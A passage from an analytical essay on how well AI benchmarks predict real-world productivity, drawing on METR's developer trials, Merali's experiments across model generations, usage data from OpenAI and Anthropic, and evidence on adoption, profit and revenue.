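The interval, which treats the departments as independent, includes zero. If GDPval gains were unrelated to use, 19 departments would still show a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. Detecting a true correlation of 0.34 four times out of five would take about 65 departments.

Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. OpenAI may focus its training on the work customers are starting to bring to its models, in which case growing demand would raise the scores. A company could also switch a department to the larger model by changing a default setting. And a message to a frontier model shows only which tool someone used, and using it may not lead to more or better work.

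OpenAI designed GDPval and sells the models, so it benefits if the test seems to forecast demand. It also holds the usage records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. Mokski and Sarkar conclude only that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage", and they write that benchmarks don't account for everything that influences usage. The study is weak evidence in GDPval's favor. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence at the next release by publishing the GDPval gains for each department before looking at what customers do.

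### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The trial's main strength was that it then used a simulated coin flip to assign each job at random to be done with or without access to AI.

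The order matters. Developers with AI might write longer code or split one job into three, which would make them look more productive in studies that count lines or submissions. Here they had already defined the jobs. The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without it took 119. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

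Becker and colleagues take the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest, but that depends on how one reads the benchmarks. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon refers to a newcomer's working time, whereas these developers knew their code extremely well. The average job took them two hours. If a newcomer would have needed ten, METR's formula with β at 1 predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete only 1 / (1 + 10) = 9% of such jobs. Read this way, the horizon gave little reason to expect a large saving, and the experts were mistaken to expect one.

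Screen recordings and interviews suggest why AI slowed the developers down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the model had no information about. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well have saved time even at the time of the study.

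METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It had trouble finding people willing to work without AI, as METR (2026) explained in a February update. The two trials gave these estimates:

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
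| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine two-hour jobs that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour job that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the long job out of the study, the measured saving is zero. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

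In a newer design, no one has to give up AI. The pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

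On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed nearly four times as many projects as Opus 4.6, though with a better setup. Fable 5 did better in both comparisons, but the ratio of benchmark scores would have been a bad estimate of the gain in speed. The pilot used only one task, optimizing code, which suits AI models well, so the 1.8 figure should not be applied to research in general.

### Merali's experiments with 13 models

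Testing whether better models make people more productive requires an experiment that randomizes among many models. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two. In one, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

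In a second experiment under the same main title, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a financial expansion, analyzing an experiment and making slides. Each task paid $15, plus another $15 if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7. Participants given any AI model earned $1.79 a minute, compared with $0.73 for those without one, an increase of 146%. That increase depends partly on the grade Merali required for the bonus, since a slightly better result could double the pay.

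For benchmarks, the more relevant result is the difference between older and newer models. Each additional year of model progress cut working time by 8%. The statistical evidence for this trend is only moderate (p ≈ 0.04). Compounded over three years, it gives:

working time: 0.92³ = 78% of the original
METR's time horizon, doubling every seven months: 2^(36/7) = about 35 times the original

A 35-fold increase in time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, thus went along with a 22% reduction in the time professionals needed. A forecaster who assumed that productivity rises in proportion to the time horizon would have greatly overestimated the gain. The gain was smaller partly because people spend some of a 26-minute task reading the instructions and deciding what to hand in, which a better model can't shorten much. The experiment also left out the longer jobs that a longer horizon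 lets a model attempt.

The difference was sharper for the quality of the work, which rose steadily with computing power when models worked alone but stayed flat from one model generation to the next when people used them. Merali attributes this to people stopping once a result seems good enough. Grades above 5 earned no extra money, which may have encouraged them to stop, but the average grade with AI was only 3.9, so most participants still had a reason to aim higher.

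If Merali's result holds more widely, scores on tests such as GDPval, where models work alone, can rise for years while the documents that employees produce with AI get no better. The improved models would either save employees time or not help them at all.

AI helped much less on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it. On these it added $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks. This difference is probably out of date, because participants had only a text chatbot and today's agents can open the spreadsheet themselves.

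### From faster tasks to finished products

A trial of single tasks can't show whether the time saved on them leads to more products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang followed software through several stages of production, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives their main results. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by as much as 180%, but they started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases than developers without AI. App stores also received more new releases, but downloads and user reviews did not increase to match.

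Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that follows coding. The gains would also shrink somewhat if AI tools wrote more code for the same function. Under either explanation, a coding benchmark measures the stage of production where AI has its largest effect. An economist who assumed that 180% more coding meant 180% more software would overestimate the rise in releases sixfold.

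People's own estimates are a poor substitute for these measurements. The Decoder summarizes a 2025 OpenAI report in which ChatGPT Enterprise users said they saved an average of 40 to 60 minutes per active workday, or 8–13% of an eight-hour day. They may be right, but the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own time savings by 39 percentage points, even after weeks of experience. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast because of AI, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the increases are that large. It still makes sense that the estimates are lower for value than for speed, because people use a fast tool partly for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

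### What usage records add

AI companies also have records of what people ask their models to do. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task, and Anthropic based its estimates of time saved on such conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced a similar public dataset in October, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can match it to other economic statistics.

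These records include work that no evaluator thought to test, and they show how much of it people do and how their ways of working change. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. A one-shot test like GDPval can't show that people have started managing several agents.

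A record of a request does not show whether the result was good. If an account manager asks for the same quotation five times because the prices keep coming out wrong, the records will contain five requests for sales work, even though the company ends up with only one quotation. Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, has a similar weakness. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. This does not show that the legal staff did 13 times as much work, because agents produce a lot of text before reaching an answer and OpenAI's staff are strongly encouraged to use them.

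Unlike these records, task tests grade the finished work and give every model the same assignment. They can also find abilities that nobody uses yet. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* compares predictions of which tasks AI could speed up with actual use of Claude. The predictions exceeded use in every major group of occupations. Some of that difference must be untapped potential, but some could come from overprediction or from people doing the same tasks with another company's model. An evaluator could separate these explanations by testing models on the tasks that few people bring to Claude. If the models do them badly, the predictions were wrong. Otherwise, something else is keeping people away, such as a rule against uploading patients' records.

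### Adoption, profit and revenue

Across the whole economy, AI is spreading quickly from a low base. A quarter of US businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge that it has had little effect on total productivity so far, and attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that came before generative AI. They finished most of this analysis in June, so it does not cover models released in the autumn.

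In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, although the models had improved enormously since. But profit can stay flat while productivity rises. If every translation agency in a city cuts its costs by 20% and competition forces them all to pass the savings on to customers, translations get cheaper but the agencies' profits don't rise.

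OpenAI's August 2026 report on business customers found no meaningful link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, points out that the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. The result therefore shows that companies with high revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more than others, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT raised revenue. OpenAI paid two of the report's five authors as contractors.

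AI companies' revenue is better evidence that the models are useful, because customers are spending money and can stop. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that investors expect Anthropic's revenue to reach an annual rate of $100–120 billion by the end of 2026. Even if all of it came from the United States, that would be 0.3–0.4% of US GDP. If customers know what they are buying, the models must be worth at least what they pay. But some are surely paying for experiments they will later abandon. An annual rate is also calculated by multiplying revenue from a short recent period, so it is higher than a growing company's revenue for the year.

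Revenue is also weak evidence about any particular benchmark, because a company's sales depend on its prices, sales staff and rivals as well as on its models' abilities.

### Why high scores can go with small effects

Slow organizational change is the most familiar explanation. Firms have to train staff, connect the model to their files, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. OpenAI favors this explanation in a report quoted in Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, which says that better capabilities alone do not raise productivity and that businesses and countries must build AI much more deeply into their work. Heise notes that OpenAI would profit from the extra use and doesn't consider whether AI may not be ready for some jobs. The low rates of intensive use in the Federal Reserve paper fit this explanation well. METR's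 first trial does not, because the developers could choose their own tools and methods, faced no procedural obstacles and still lost time.

If benchmark tasks are unrepresentative, even skilled people who are free to work as they like should gain little from AI. This explanation fits METR's first trial much better, because the developers' projects were full of context that no benchmark task includes. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, which used far newer models, also support it.

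If AI output takes work to review, we should expect a large increase in drafts and a much smaller one in finished work. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in software. The GDPval savings formula and METR's review of code that had passed its tests would also lead us to expect it.

Poor measurement may hide effects that are already there. Because AI had become more useful, METR's second trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Even large local gains can be hard to see in national figures. If AI makes 5% of workers 20% more productive over three years, total output rises by 1%, which adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. Economists could easily attribute a change of that size to something else.

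These explanations can all be true at once, and their importance changes as the models improve. Unrepresentative tasks and unreliable output probably explain most of the early-2025 slowdown. They explain less of what happened in late 2026, when people were handing agents whole days of work. Slow adoption now seems the largest factor for most firms, which still use AI little, but for heavy users it is more likely to be the time spent reviewing AI output.

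### Slow diffusion or rapid change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best current case for gradual effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability, even though they call the technology transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would mean that most benchmarks increasingly overstate what AI can do. If they are right, we would expect both the flat profit figures and the way gains shrink between writing code and releasing software.

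People who expect rapid effects can point to the AI companies. A small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

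The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The assessment also measures the speed of research largely by how fast models' scores rise, so it can't establish that higher scores lead to results outside the tests. It is much better evidence that a firm can reorganize around AI within a year or two if its staff understand the technology and want to use it.

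Small effects so far would also be an unreliable predictor of later ones if the economy responds in jumps. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that transformation depends on AI agents' skills and also on thresholds in how well they coordinate. Benchmarks that test one model alone would not show that such a threshold was near, and neither would productivity figures from before it was reached.

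*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes one scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper presents these scenarios as illustrations and doesn't forecast which will happen.

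The two views imply different outcomes for firms that have already reorganized. If organizational change is the main obstacle, companies that rebuilt their work around agents in 2026 should get more finished work from each new model without much further effort, and their lead over competitors should widen with every release. If the main obstacle is the gap between checkable and open-ended work, even these companies should see their gains level off once agents have taken over the checkable part. Nobody has yet published figures on output, as opposed to tokens or messages, that would distinguish between the two views.
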